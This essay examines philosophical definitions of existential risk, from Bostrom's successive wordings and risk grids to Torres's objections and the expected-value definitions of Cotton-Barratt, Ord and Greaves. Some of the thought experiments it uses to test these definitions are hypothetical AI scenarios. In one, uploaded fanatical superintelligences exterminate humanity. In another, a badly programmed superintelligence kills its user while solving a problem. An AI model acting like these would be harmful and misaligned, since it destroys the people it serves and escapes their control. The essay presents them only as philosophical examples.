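# Émile P. Torres's "Existential risks: a philosophical analysis" and the definitions of Bostrom and Ord

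## What did "existential risk" mean before Torres's paper?

"Existential risk" is a term for dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, examined five definitions of the term in "Existential risks: a philosophical analysis", which the journal *Inquiry* published online in 2019. The choice of definition matters in practice because people mostly use the term for the worst things that could happen, so it affects what research and policy ought to try hardest to prevent. For example, a worldwide dictatorship that never ends counts under some definitions but not others, because people would still be alive.

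The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its current use in *Existential Risks* (2002) and reworded the definition twice over the next eleven years.

### Risks, catastrophes and global catastrophes

An existential catastrophe is an event, such as human extinction, and an existential risk is the chance that it occurs. People sometimes confuse the two. The research group Convergence Analysis found an example in a paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that each global pandemic arising from a certain kind of research had "only a one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential risk". Read literally, this can't be right, because any global pandemic carries at least some small risk of extinction, as Beard and colleagues noted, so every one of them would "cause" an existential risk. Presumably Millett and Snyder-Beattie meant that one such pandemic in ten thousand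 would wipe humanity out.

Bostrom calls the first atomic explosion the first man-made existential risk. Some of the people who built the bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because by "probability" he means the best estimate available at the time, and nobody could then put that estimate at zero.

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) treated existential risks as an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks, a term they used loosely for anything that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars doesn't qualify. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million or costs 10 trillion does, even if some region escapes it. The editors deliberately left the threshold between these vague.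 Their list of past global catastrophes includes the Black Death and both world wars, and humanity recovered from all of them. But in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (2006), a short piece for the World Economic Forum's annual magazine, Bostrom had described a global catastrophic risk as one that could kill tens or hundreds of millions while falling far short of ending the human race, which makes it sound like a separate and lesser category.

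### Bostrom's definition and its revisions

In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where "an adverse outcome would either annihilate ...".

Annihilation is the easier half to understand, but it does not mean exactly the extinction of the human species. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, and "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and a culture that accumulates. If our descendants evolved or engineered themselves into something other than *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a catastrophe. He even suggests that permanently ruling out such a change might be one. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, took the same view in an FAQ reproduced on the online forum LessWrong, but added that replacement by machines or another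 species might be a catastrophe if the newcomers' lives were much worse than ours.

The other half covers outcomes that people survive. "Permanently" excludes anything humanity recovers from, however horrible. Bostrom's examples are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade. "Drastically" excludes small losses, though he gives no threshold. "Potential" is the most important term, but he never properly defines it, as Convergence Analysis also observed. Instead, he gives scenarios. In one, civilisation collapses and the survivors can never rebuild it because their predecessors used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easy to reach. In another, a world government secures itself against revolt with surveillance and mind control, then stops all further development. In 2002 he described the loss in such cases as that of humanity's chance to become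 "posthuman". By 2013 he preferred the term "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

Bostrom puts a stagnant but living civilisation in the same category as a dead one. The reasoning goes back to a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second ends human history, which might otherwise run for another billion years. If extinction is so bad because it forfeits the future, then a disaster that leaves survivors but forfeits most of that future is bad for the same reason. Torres (2015), in *A New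 Typology of Risks*, rejected other parts of Bostrom's scheme but agreed that a permanent global tyranny could prevent future worthwhile lives as effectively as annihilation.

In 2008 Bostrom and Cirkovic replaced "potential" with "quality of life", writing of a permanent and drastic reduction compared with what would otherwise have been possible. This change is stranger than it looks, because Bostrom's case for caring about existential risk rests on the number of possible future lives, and quality of life, read literally, has nothing to do with how many lives there are.

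In 2013, Bostrom revised the definition to include potential again. He wrote that an existential risk threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic ...". The two adjectives that matter here are "premature" and "desirable".

Premature extinction is extinction before technological maturity. Without the qualifier "premature", the eventual heat death of the universe would be an unavoidable existential catastrophe. If humanity has realised a reasonably large part of its potential before physical limits bring it to an end, Bostrom calls that end an existential success. He had made the same exception in 2002, but in the discussion rather than the definition.

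"Desirable" answers the question of what the potential is potential *for*. A civilisation of machines with no consciousness could be immensely rich and capable, and in some thin sense it would have fulfilled Earth's potential. Bostrom wants to count it as a disaster, and to do that he needs a judgement about which futures are worth having. He admits that this makes existential risk partly an evaluative notion. He also follows the admission somewhere interesting: if a perfectly reliable genie offered humanity any future it wished for, he says, we would still face an existential risk, that of choosing badly. (Torres's complaints about the definition start partly from this dependence on values.)

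Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers also differ over whether extinction counts when it is not bad. In 2002 he held that collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster if it really were better not to exist. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction, including any that might be relatively benign under some theory of value, and denied that badness was part of the definition.

### Catastrophes with survivors

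In 2013, Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes, which are really classes of catastrophe. One is human extinction, and the other three describe what "destruction of potential" could look like.

In *permanent stagnation* humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, level off a little above where it is now, or keep collapsing and rebuilding. Bostrom is fairly sceptical about the first and last of these. He thinks one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent one has to explain why they wouldn't. An endless cycle would need a cause that brings down world civilisation every time without ever killing everybody.

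*Flawed realisation* means that humanity gets the technology but irreversibly wastes it. The unconscious machines are one example. Another is a future that starts well but is bound to decay, for instance because humanity has split into competing factions that can't be reunited.

*Subsequent ruination* occurs when things go well at technological maturity but something, such as a hostile alien civilisation, wrecks them afterwards. Bostrom includes it mostly for completeness, since all anyone can do about it now is help humanity reach maturity in good shape.

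He regards all three as comparable in seriousness to extinction. He also says that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, so only flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require value judgements. That seems broadly right, since whether civilisation has stopped developing is a factual question, whereas deciding whether it has wasted its development requires a value judgement.

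### The scope-and-severity grid

Bostrom also defined existential risks by their place in a table. One axis is scope, or how many people a risk affects. The other is how badly it affects them, which he first called intensity and later severity. Probability would be a third axis, but he did not include it in the table.

The 2002 version has six cells. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, and a fatal car crash is a personal, terminal one. Genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable, while existential risks are global and terminal. "Terminal" also covers victims who survive but whose prospects are irreversibly crippled, so a lifetime prison sentence is terminal for the prisoner. If the word covered only death, the table would contradict the definition, because the stagnant civilisation would not belong in the existential cell.

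Ageing is a problem for this first grid. It affects and kills everyone, so it should count as global and terminal, yet the human population continues. Torres suspected that this was why the 2008 version added a row for "trans-generational" risks, which affect all the generations that could ever exist. The suspicion is plausible, because Bostrom and Cirkovic put ageing in the global, terminal cell, with a question mark, and moved existential risks up to the new row. They also added a column for imperceptible harms, such as the loss of one hair. The Spanish flu is in the global, endurable cell. Global catastrophic risks occupy the four cells in the upper right corner, and existential risks occupy the outermost of these.

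In 2013 Bostrom split the top row again. "Trans-generational" now meant numerous generations, and a new label, "pan-generational", meant all or almost all of them. He also replaced "terminal" with "crushing", which is more accurate because people can survive harm of this severity.

| Version | Scope | Intensity or severity | Where existential risks sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | personal, local, global | endurable, terminal | global and terminal |
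| 2008 | personal, local, global, trans-generational | imperceptible, endurable, terminal | trans-generational and terminal |
| 2013 | personal, local, global, trans-generational, pan-generational | imperceptible, endurable, crushing | pan-generational and crushing |

In the 2008 and 2013 versions, Bostrom allows for even worse outcomes by including a "cosmic" scope, where a disaster also destroys the chance of intelligent life arising elsewhere in the reachable universe, and a "hellish" severity, for fates worse than death.

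### The extinction definition

Many people use the term more simply, to mean a risk of human extinction. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, thought that writers more often used it this way, and quoted a statement on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk that an existential risk "threatens the existence of our entire species". Bostrom had also noted in 2013 that most discussion until then had dealt only with extinction. On the extinction definition, only the end of humanity, or of its descendants, is an existential catastrophe. This excludes permanent stagnation and everything in the previous two classes of wasted futures.

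Bostrom's own texts sometimes drift toward equating existential risk with extinction. The subtitle of the 2002 paper is "Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards", and immediately after the formal definition he adds that in an existential risk "humankind as a whole is imperiled", a phrase that Torres picked up on. He opens the 2006 essay by asking when our species will join the dinosaurs and the dodos. He then gives the full two-part definition, but immediately infers from our still being here that no existential disaster has ever happened. This follows only on the extinction definition, since we could have survived a disaster that permanently curtailed our potential. Later in the same essay he describes a totalitarian world government as an existential catastrophe, so he had not abandoned the wider view. Extinction tends to dominate the discussion because it is the example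 that everyone understands.

Estimates of the risk also differed in what they measured. In 2006 Bostrom listed together estimates of three different outcomes. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction within five centuries above 30 per cent. The astronomer Martin Rees gave our present civilisation at most a 50 per cent chance of surviving this century. Bostrom himself had said it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. In 2013 he called figures of 10 to 20 per cent for *total* existential risk this century fairly typical. His footnote supports this with two figures for extinction alone. One is the median of an informal poll, 19 per cent. The other comes from a British government review of climate economics, which assumed a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, or about 9.5 per cent over a century. Bostrom's definition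 also covers outcomes other than extinction, so these figures can give at most a lower bound for the total.

### Expected value

The expected value of an uncertain future is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If there is a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of one worth nothing, the expected value is (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 0) = 90.

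Bostrom uses the following kind of calculation to argue that reducing existential risk should come first. Suppose that Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That allows at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup>, is then worth 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives, or a hundred million. The argument assumes that the value of lives simply adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived and whether or not the person would have existed anyway. Many philosophers reject these assumptions, and Bostrom states that they are simplifications.

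So far, expected value has measured how much would be lost in an existential catastrophe, but Bostrom defines such a catastrophe in terms of "potential". In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed defining it in terms of expected value.

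## What did Torres find wrong with Bostrom's definition?

Torres first set out objections to Bostrom's definition in two short essays on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, in early 2015, the same year as Cotton-Barratt and Ord's proposal. The January essay is about the definition itself, and the February one is mostly about the scope-and-severity grid. Both came out four years before the *Inquiry* paper and number their definitions differently from it. The January essay has three definitions, while the paper has five. In that essay, "Definition #1" is Bostrom's, "Definition #2" is the extinction definition, and "Definition #3" is Torres's own suggestion.

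Torres focused mostly on Bostrom's 2002 wording and the 2008 grid, although the 2013 revision had been out for two years and had already dealt with some of the problems.

### Good extinction and bad extinction

Torres describes the two main counterexamples as "Gettier-like", after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who showed that a belief can satisfy the standard definition of knowledge without being knowledge. Similarly, a definition of existential catastrophe might include events that aren't existential catastrophes, or exclude some that are.

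"Good extinction" is a problem for defining an existential catastrophe as the extinction of our species, but not for Bostrom's definition. Suppose that over millions of years natural selection turns *Homo sapiens* into a new species, which Torres names *Gedanken experimentus*. Its members are wiser, fitter and more altruistic than we are. They invent technologies that could destroy the universe, but also find a way to ensure that nobody ever uses them that way. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, so the extinction definition counts this as an existential catastrophe. But nobody had to die early for it to happen, and most of us would be glad to have such descendants. Torres notes that Bostrom's definition gets this case right, because intelligent life from Earth still exists and is doing better than ever.

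The obvious fix is to stop tying the extinction definition to a species, as Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* page had already done with "humanity". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) starts with the extinction of the human species, rejects that partly because our successors might count as a new species without this being a cause for concern, and arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". *Gedanken experimentus* is not a counterexample to that version. Good extinction therefore refutes only a crude form of the extinction definition, though people did use that form.

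"Bad extinction" is a harder case, and it is a problem for Bostrom. It begins when someone uploads a conscious human mind to a supercomputer, where it thinks far faster than any brain. The upload copies itself until there is a society of these minds. They start building a superintelligence, and because each improvement makes them better at producing the next, they soon exceed us in intelligence roughly as much as we exceed guinea pigs. The original upload was a religious extremist, and all the copies share its beliefs and keep them as they become more intelligent. Here Torres relies on Bostrom's own "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a superintelligence could have almost any set of goals. The posthumans kill every human being, then perfect every technology, colonise the cosmos and live happily from then on.

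Under Bostrom's definition, nothing has annihilated Earth-originating intelligent life, since the posthumans come from Earth and are extremely intelligent. Nothing has curtailed its potential either, at least if "potential" means the kind of technological future Bostrom hopes for, because the posthumans get all of it. So no existential catastrophe has occurred. Torres thinks Bostrom can't want this result, since much of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is about how to stop our creations from killing us.

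Bostrom had described a similar case in 2002, a "take-over by a transcending upload". He counted it as existential because a world shaped by one egoist's preferences might well contain only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. He could reply that the same might be true of a world shaped by fanatics, but that reply doesn't work because Torres stipulates that these fanatics flourish.

Another of Bostrom's examples suggests that he didn't always apply his own wording strictly. Someone asks a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom lists this among the "bangs", his 2002 name for sudden disasters in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct. But the machine is intelligent and comes from Earth, so unless it doesn't count as "life", Earth-originating intelligent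 life has survived. Bostrom could have said that the machine destroyed our potential. He classed the case as extinction instead, which suggests he was thinking of *human* extinction and somewhat supports Torres.

A defender of Bostrom could also accept the result. Greaves comes close to this. She argues that if another kind of being replaced us, this "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view", provided that the newcomers were intelligent and sentient like us. She even allows that machines without feelings could replace us without catastrophe if they then created large numbers of beings with good lives. The Future of Humanity Institute doesn't go quite so far, because its point about successors concerns humans who evolve or replace themselves, and the humans in Torres's scenario didn't choose to be replaced.

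Bostrom's arithmetic supports Greaves's conclusion. If the future could hold 10<sup>16</sup> lives, killing the about seven billion people alive in 2015 would remove less than a millionth of them. This would be the worst crime in history, but it would barely reduce the value of the future as long as the posthumans were as numerous and as happy as our descendants would have been.

Whether that is tolerable depends on whether the end of humanity matters only because of the value it prevents. Torres wanted the destruction of our lineage to count as an existential catastrophe even if its destroyers had a higher moral status than we do. But Torres wasn't entirely settled on this, and mentioned in the same essay scenarios in which annihilation by future AIs might be "morally recommendable". A decade later, in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) still called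 the question of whether such an extinction would be bad "deceptively complex".

### "Intelligent life", "potential" and "permanent"

In the January essay, Torres also objects that the main words in Bostrom's definition are unclear. For example, if a decades-long volcanic winter killed every human but chimpanzees survived, it is unclear whether that would count as annihilating Earth-originating intelligent life. Torres thinks it would be wrong to say that chimps aren't intelligent.

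Bostrom's 2013 definition of "intelligent" answers this, because it excludes chimps. That may be too anthropocentric, as Torres feared, but it's reasonably clear. Greaves also gives a reason for drawing the line around there. Humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most other species, and no other species on Earth has a realistic prospect of settling other planets, so our extinction would plausibly be a far greater loss than theirs. It's more awkward that the chimps' descendants might build a civilisation of their own in tens of millions of years, because then the volcano would have delayed Earth's potential rather than destroyed it.

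The word "potential" is a bigger problem. A transhumanist, who wants technology to take us beyond our present biological limits, thinks we fulfil our potential by becoming posthuman and by continuing to grow in numbers, wealth and efficiency. An anarcho-primitivist thinks we went wrong when we gave up hunting and gathering 12,000 years ago, and that we would fulfil our potential by going back. Torres adds that others would measure progress by happiness, as in Bhutan, rather than by economic output. No "facts of the matter" could settle the dispute, and it extends even to one of Bostrom's standard examples of a catastrophe, a permanent return to pre-industrial life. For the primitivist, that is roughly the goal, though presumably not if it required billions of people to die.

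The Future of Humanity Institute took the transhumanist side of this dispute. According to its FAQ, a permanent failure to develop advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity can't fully realise its potential without such technology.

An example in Bostrom's 2002 paper shows that what counts as an existential risk can depend on the choice of values. If a desirable posthuman world has to include as many as possible of the people alive today, then even a smooth transition to that world eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because without life extension or cryonics nearly all of those people would be dead by then. Bostrom noted that the "if" hid a profound problem about value, which he didn't try to solve.

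Torres thought that value judgements complicate a definition, not that a definition must avoid them. Greaves sees no clear advantage in either a purely descriptive definition or an evaluative one. With a descriptive definition, people who disagree about values would agree on which events were existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad those events were. With an evaluative definition, they would agree on how bad existential catastrophes were but disagree about which events counted as one.

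That seems right as a point about definitions, but "existential catastrophe" sounds terrible to everyone, so whoever decides what "potential" means strongly influences what other people try to prevent. Cremer and Kemp similarly argue in *Democratising Risk* that abstract and ambiguous definitions often mask moral assumptions, and that the "techno-utopian" approach to existential risk does not represent what the wider public wants. Torres's own view also hardened. In a comment under the article by Convergence Analysis, Torres linked to a later critique of the "radical utopianism and valuation of imaginary lives" behind the most prominent notion of existential risk.

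In a bracketed aside, Torres makes a good objection to the word "permanent". Under Bostrom's definition, a disaster that cripples civilisation for millions or even billions of years isn't existential if civilisation then recovers, because the damage wasn't permanent. For example, if Earth had a billion habitable years left and recovery took 900 million, the definition would exclude the disaster even though nine tenths of the available time would be gone.

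Greaves notes in a footnote that a loss can be permanent in two senses. Either the future never stops being worse than it would have been, or nothing that happens later makes up for the loss. The 900-million-year dark age is permanent only in the second, weaker sense. Greaves considers another such case, in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all with lives of unrelieved torture, and everything returns to normal after 2200. This could be as great a loss as extinction, but she thinks it might be reasonable to leave it out, because the dangers that people actually worry about would make the whole future worse. That is also a fair reply to Torres. A civilisation could stay in a dark age for hundreds of millions of years and then recover, but nobody is planning for that danger.

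### Space and time on one axis

Torres objects that the grid's vertical axis mixes how far a harm spreads ("personal", "local" and "global") with how long it lasts ("trans-generational"). Torres gives the example of a germline mutation, which a person can pass on to their children. It may affect only one person at any given moment, but it can continue down the generations indefinitely. The grid has no cell for a harm that is both personal and trans-generational. The bombing of Hiroshima and Superstorm Sandy, which hit New York in 2012, were both local, but only the bombing had effects that more than one generation has had to deal with.

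To repair the definition, Torres separates the number of people a harm affects at one moment from the number it affects over time. Together with intensity, these give three dimensions. Torres then redefines an existential risk as a catastrophe that is global in space, transgenerational in time and terminal in intensity.

Torres's new scheme is meant to classify ageing correctly. Ageing kills everyone, so it is global and terminal, but Torres classes it as merely "generational" because individuals die of it while the population carries on. This doesn't really work, because if we count the people ageing affects over time, we get everybody in every generation, unless someone finds a cure. That would make it global, transgenerational and terminal, and therefore an existential risk. Torres gets the right answer only by switching from counting people to asking whether the population survives, and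 that switch has nothing to do with separating space from time.

A smaller difficulty is that Torres counted Hiroshima's effects as transgenerational in January because multiple generations had dealt with them. In February, Torres used the word to mean something like "permanent" or "irreversible", which doesn't fit Hiroshima because the city recovered.

Bostrom's 2013 grid would have helped with the Hiroshima example, because it gave "pan-generational" harms their own row. Torres set this change aside in a footnote. The change doesn't answer the main objection, because both generational labels are still on the same axis as "personal" and "local", and the mutation still fits in no row. Bostrom's better reply is that "scope" just means the number of people at risk. A mutation that reaches a thousand descendants then has the same scope as a fire in a village of a thousand, so one axis is enough,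 even if its labels are misleading. The objection matters little for existential risks, which are at the extreme of both space and time however one draws the table.

The February essay also objects to using "terminal" for harms that people survive, though Bostrom had dropped the word by then. Torres wanted to restore its dictionary meaning, the end of something. But if existential risks have to be terminal in that sense, only extinction qualifies, and the everlasting dictatorship does not. Torres saw this and decided that some survivable disasters should count, partly because nobody could recover from them or use the lessons to avoid the next one. That requires someone to judge which survivable disasters are bad enough, as Bostrom's "drastically" already did.

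### Populations "we care about"

Separating space from time doesn't help distinguish good extinction from bad, which requires deciding *whose* extinction matters. Torres therefore added that the catastrophe must affect "either our current population or any future population that we care about". A footnote extends this to populations we would care about if we knew about them. Under this definition, becoming *Gedanken experimentus* isn't an existential catastrophe if we would be happy to do so, but being exterminated by fanatical posthumans is one if we don't want it, however well the posthumans fare afterwards.

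But it is unclear who "we" are. The extremist's fellow believers might be delighted with the posthumans, and a transhumanist who values progress above everything might care about them more than about us. If "we" means most people, the definition depends on public opinion, and many people may care very little about whoever is alive in ten thousand years. If most people don't care, the extinction of those future people wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe. A world government could keep a future extinction from counting as one by teaching everyone not to care about their descendants. The footnote covers populations we don't know about, but not those we know about and don't care about.

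Asking instead which populations we *ought* to care about would bring back the disagreement about values that made "potential" so troublesome. Greaves avoids "we" by testing whether the successors are intelligent and sentient, but flourishing fanatics could pass that test, which is the result Torres was trying to avoid. Torres offered the 2015 definition only as a starting point for discussion, and neither of the two definitions Torres recommended in 2019 mentions what anyone cares about.

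## What does the 2019 paper argue, and does its pluralism work?

By 2019 Torres no longer recommended a single definition. The *Inquiry* paper examines five and tentatively concludes that scholars should choose between them depending on context, which Torres calls a pluralistic approach. The abstract names only two of the five. Torres thinks it best to define existential risks as "risks of human extinction or civilizational collapse" when communicating with the public. For establishing existential risk studies as a legitimate field of science and philosophy, the most effective definition "may be" a "significant loss of expected value". Torres seems surer of the public definition than of the academic one.

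In the January 2015 essay, Torres objected to definitions that gave the wrong answer about imaginary cases, but a pluralist can accept some wrong answers if the definition suits the people who use it. A definition for the public mainly has to be clear, while one for academics can be technical if it covers what they ought to study.

The journal put the paper online in 2019 but didn't print it until 2023, so some bibliographies give the later date. The paper predates Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), though the later date makes it look like a reply. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could kill everyone and how likely it is, cites the paper as "Torres (2023A)" and refers readers to it for further discussion of definitions. Greaves covers much the same ground in her 2023 working paper but doesn't list it among her references. Cremer and Kemp cite other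 work by Torres in *Democratising Risk* but not this paper, and they write that the few people who had proposed alternative frameworks for the field hadn't offered alternative definitions of existential risk.

### The expected-value definition

The academic definition has a precedent in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), a four-page technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute. In it, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use two imaginary dictatorships to argue for defining existential catastrophe by expected value.

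In the first example, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades and everyone dies. On the extinction definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that most of the damage was done when the regime took over, because after that humanity was bound to die out eventually. Bostrom's 2013 definition gets this right, since the takeover permanently destroyed humanity's potential.

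The second example is the same except that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. It is unclear whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, and either answer is awkward. If it isn't, the definition leaves out the kind of event that we should try to prevent. If it is, and people later escape and recover, then the loss wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential isn't all-or-nothing. They instead define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys "a large fraction of expected value".

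Suppose, for example, that a free future is worth 100 and life under a permanent dictatorship is worth 0. Before the takeover, a free future is certain, so expected value is 100. After it, there is a 1 per cent chance of escape, so expected value is (0.01 × 100) + (0.99 × 0) = 1. The takeover has destroyed 99 per cent of expected value, which is an existential catastrophe on any reasonable threshold. If the regime later closes off the last way out, expected value falls from 1 to 0, and this is a second existential catastrophe because it destroys all the value that remained.

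Giving both events the same name is slightly odd when one lowered the chance by 99 percentage points and the other by 1. But that 1 per cent chance was all that people living under the regime had left, so it would make sense for them to protect it as carefully as we should protect the 100 per cent.

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field up to 2020, Beard and Torres (2024) describe the troublesome case as a totalitarian state that oppresses people for a while and then collapses. This omits the most important detail, how unlikely the collapse was beforehand. If everyone could see that the regime would fall within ten years, the takeover would hardly reduce expected value, and the definition would rightly exclude it.

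Torres's phrase "significant loss of expected value" also leaves out the important word "fraction". A war that killed a hundred million people would be a significant loss by any ordinary standard, but only a hundred-millionth of Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also named the opposite of an existential catastrophe. They call it an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. Humanity's escape from the dictatorship would be one, because expected value would jump from 1 back to 100. The origin of life on Earth may have been another. They call the chance of such an event an "existential hope". They suggest that some people work to reduce existential risk, while others, who try to prepare the world for whatever may come, work to increase existential hope.

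Greaves doubts that these are different projects. Suppose we have an even chance of a future worth 100 or one worth 0, so that expected value is 50. Getting the good future would double that value, and getting the bad one would reduce it to 0. Anything that makes the good future more likely then both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

### Which probabilities, and a fraction of what?

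Greaves ends up favouring an expected-value definition too, but she shows how much the short version leaves open.

One could drop the word "expected" and count only the value that an event actually destroys, which Greaves considers a reasonable option. The takeover with a 1 per cent chance of escape would then have a 99 per cent chance of being an existential catastrophe, and people at the time couldn't be sure whether it was one. More strangely, trivial acts could qualify. If I help someone across the road, and this changes who is born later, and one of those people becomes a world dictator, then my helping them was an existential catastrophe. Greaves doesn't think this is fatal to the definition, but it is one reason to prefer expected value, because nobody could have expected the road-crossing to do any harm.

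A "large fraction" also has to be a fraction of something. It can't be all the value in the universe. If happy aliens elsewhere were worth 900 and humanity's future 100, then human extinction would destroy only a tenth of the total. Greaves therefore measures losses against what would happen if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. In symbols, an event is an existential catastrophe if

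E − E<sub>C</sub> > α(E − E<sub>X</sub>),

where E is expected value before the event, E<sub>C</sub> is expected value given the event, E<sub>X</sub> is expected value given immediate painless extinction, and α is the threshold. The aliens are on both sides of each subtraction, so they cancel out.

She suggests that α might be 90 per cent but that 50 per cent would also be reasonable, and she accepts this vagueness because the concept itself is vague. The choice matters in intermediate cases. A takeover with a 30 per cent chance of escape destroys 70 per cent of expected value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe only on the lower threshold. The lower threshold also blurs the line between a risk and a catastrophe. If an invention gave humanity a 60 per cent chance of dying out, expected value would fall from 100 to 40 as soon as it was built, so the invention would already be an existential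 catastrophe, even if humanity then survived.

The formula gives the wrong result if the future becomes worse than extinction. Suppose life under the dictatorship is worth −50 rather than 0. The takeover now reduces expected value from 100 to −48.5, which the formula correctly counts as a catastrophe. But because expected value is then negative, the right-hand side of the formula is negative too, and even a small improvement would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves does warn that her benchmark assumes premature extinction would be enormously bad, which it wouldn't be under this regime.

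The hardest question is which probabilities to use. Greaves imagines a "secret lock-in", in which a dictatorship takes over the world and advanced AI makes it permanent, but only the regime's inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it, and people organise a resistance. Suppose that, on the evidence available to them, the chance of success is 40 per cent. If they discover the truth, their estimate of expected value falls from 40 to 0. It seems more natural to say that the existential catastrophe happened at the takeover than at the discovery.

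Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid this problem because they mean objective probabilities. The objective chance of escape was already zero, so the discovery didn't lower it. But it isn't obvious what an objective probability is. If the laws of physics fix everything in advance, the probability of whatever happens was always 1, and no event could change expected value. One could instead use the chances we talk about at the level of politics and everyday life, as President Kennedy did when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Greaves thinks this might work, but someone would have to say which level of description is right.

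Her own preference is for evidential probabilities, meaning how likely things are on the evidence that someone has. To avoid treating bad news as a catastrophe, she asks what *would happen* if an event occurred, rather than what we would learn from it. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Similarly, discovering the lock-in doesn't cause it, so the discovery isn't an existential catastrophe. (The technical name for this way of adjusting probabilities is "counterfactual imaging".)

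This works for the discovery but makes the takeover less clear. If we describe the event as "a permanent takeover", it destroys everything. If we describe it only as "a takeover", and earlier evidence suggested a 40 per cent chance of overthrowing such a regime, it destroys 60 per cent, which might not be enough.

Greaves also adds the word "permanent" to her preferred definition, which could bring back the problem that led Cotton-Barratt and Ord to use expected value. If people escape from the dictatorship, it is unclear whether the loss was permanent. The best answer is probably to treat permanence as part of the forecast. At the time of the takeover, people could expect life to be worse for the whole of the future, and a lucky escape later doesn't change that.

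### Four cases

The two definitions Torres recommends can give different answers about the same event. The table compares them with the extinction definition and Bostrom's 2013 definition. None of these authors made this comparison, and some of the answers are debatable.

In the benign succession, our descendants gradually evolve into a wiser species. In the hostile replacement, Torres's fanatical posthumans kill us all and flourish. In the third case, civilisation collapses and the survivors eventually rebuild it. The last case is the dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of escape.

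| Is it an existential catastrophe? | Extinction | Extinction or collapse | Bostrom's 2013 definition | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign succession | No | No | No | No |
| Hostile replacement | Only if the posthumans aren't our descendants | Yes | No, if their future is desirable | No, if their future is as valuable as ours |
| Collapse with recovery | No | Yes | No | Only if recovery was unlikely at the time |
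| Dictatorship with 1% chance of escape | No | No | Unclear | Yes |

The benign succession is easy to handle as long as "human" includes our descendants. The hostile replacement is more of a problem for Torres, because the expected-value definition gives the same answer for which Torres criticised Bostrom's definition in 2015. One could avoid this by saying that the survival of our own lineage has value in itself. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would allow that, since by "value" they mean "whatever it is we care about and want in the world". But this brings back the question of who "we" are, which was the weakness of Torres's 2015 definition.

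The public definition gives the answer that Torres wanted in 2015, because most people would say that humans were extinct if posthumans had killed them all. It handles collapse less well, because "civilizational collapse" doesn't have to be permanent in ordinary English, so a dark age of a few centuries would seem to qualify. It also excludes the dictatorship, because a civilization ruled by a world government hasn't collapsed.

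Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that the definitions agree much of the time. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe under all four. But they disagree about the dictatorship, the case that motivated the expected-value definition. A scholar who followed Torres's advice would have to call it an existential catastrophe in a journal and then say on the radio that it isn't one.

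### Does each definition suit its audience?

The case for the public definition is fairly strong. People already know what extinction and collapse are, and can want to avoid them without accepting any particular vision of the future. Beard and Torres argue that if the field's aim is to explore posthuman life and create on the order of 10<sup>46</sup> future people, most people will find it absurd. They are more likely to consider a definition that mentions none of this.

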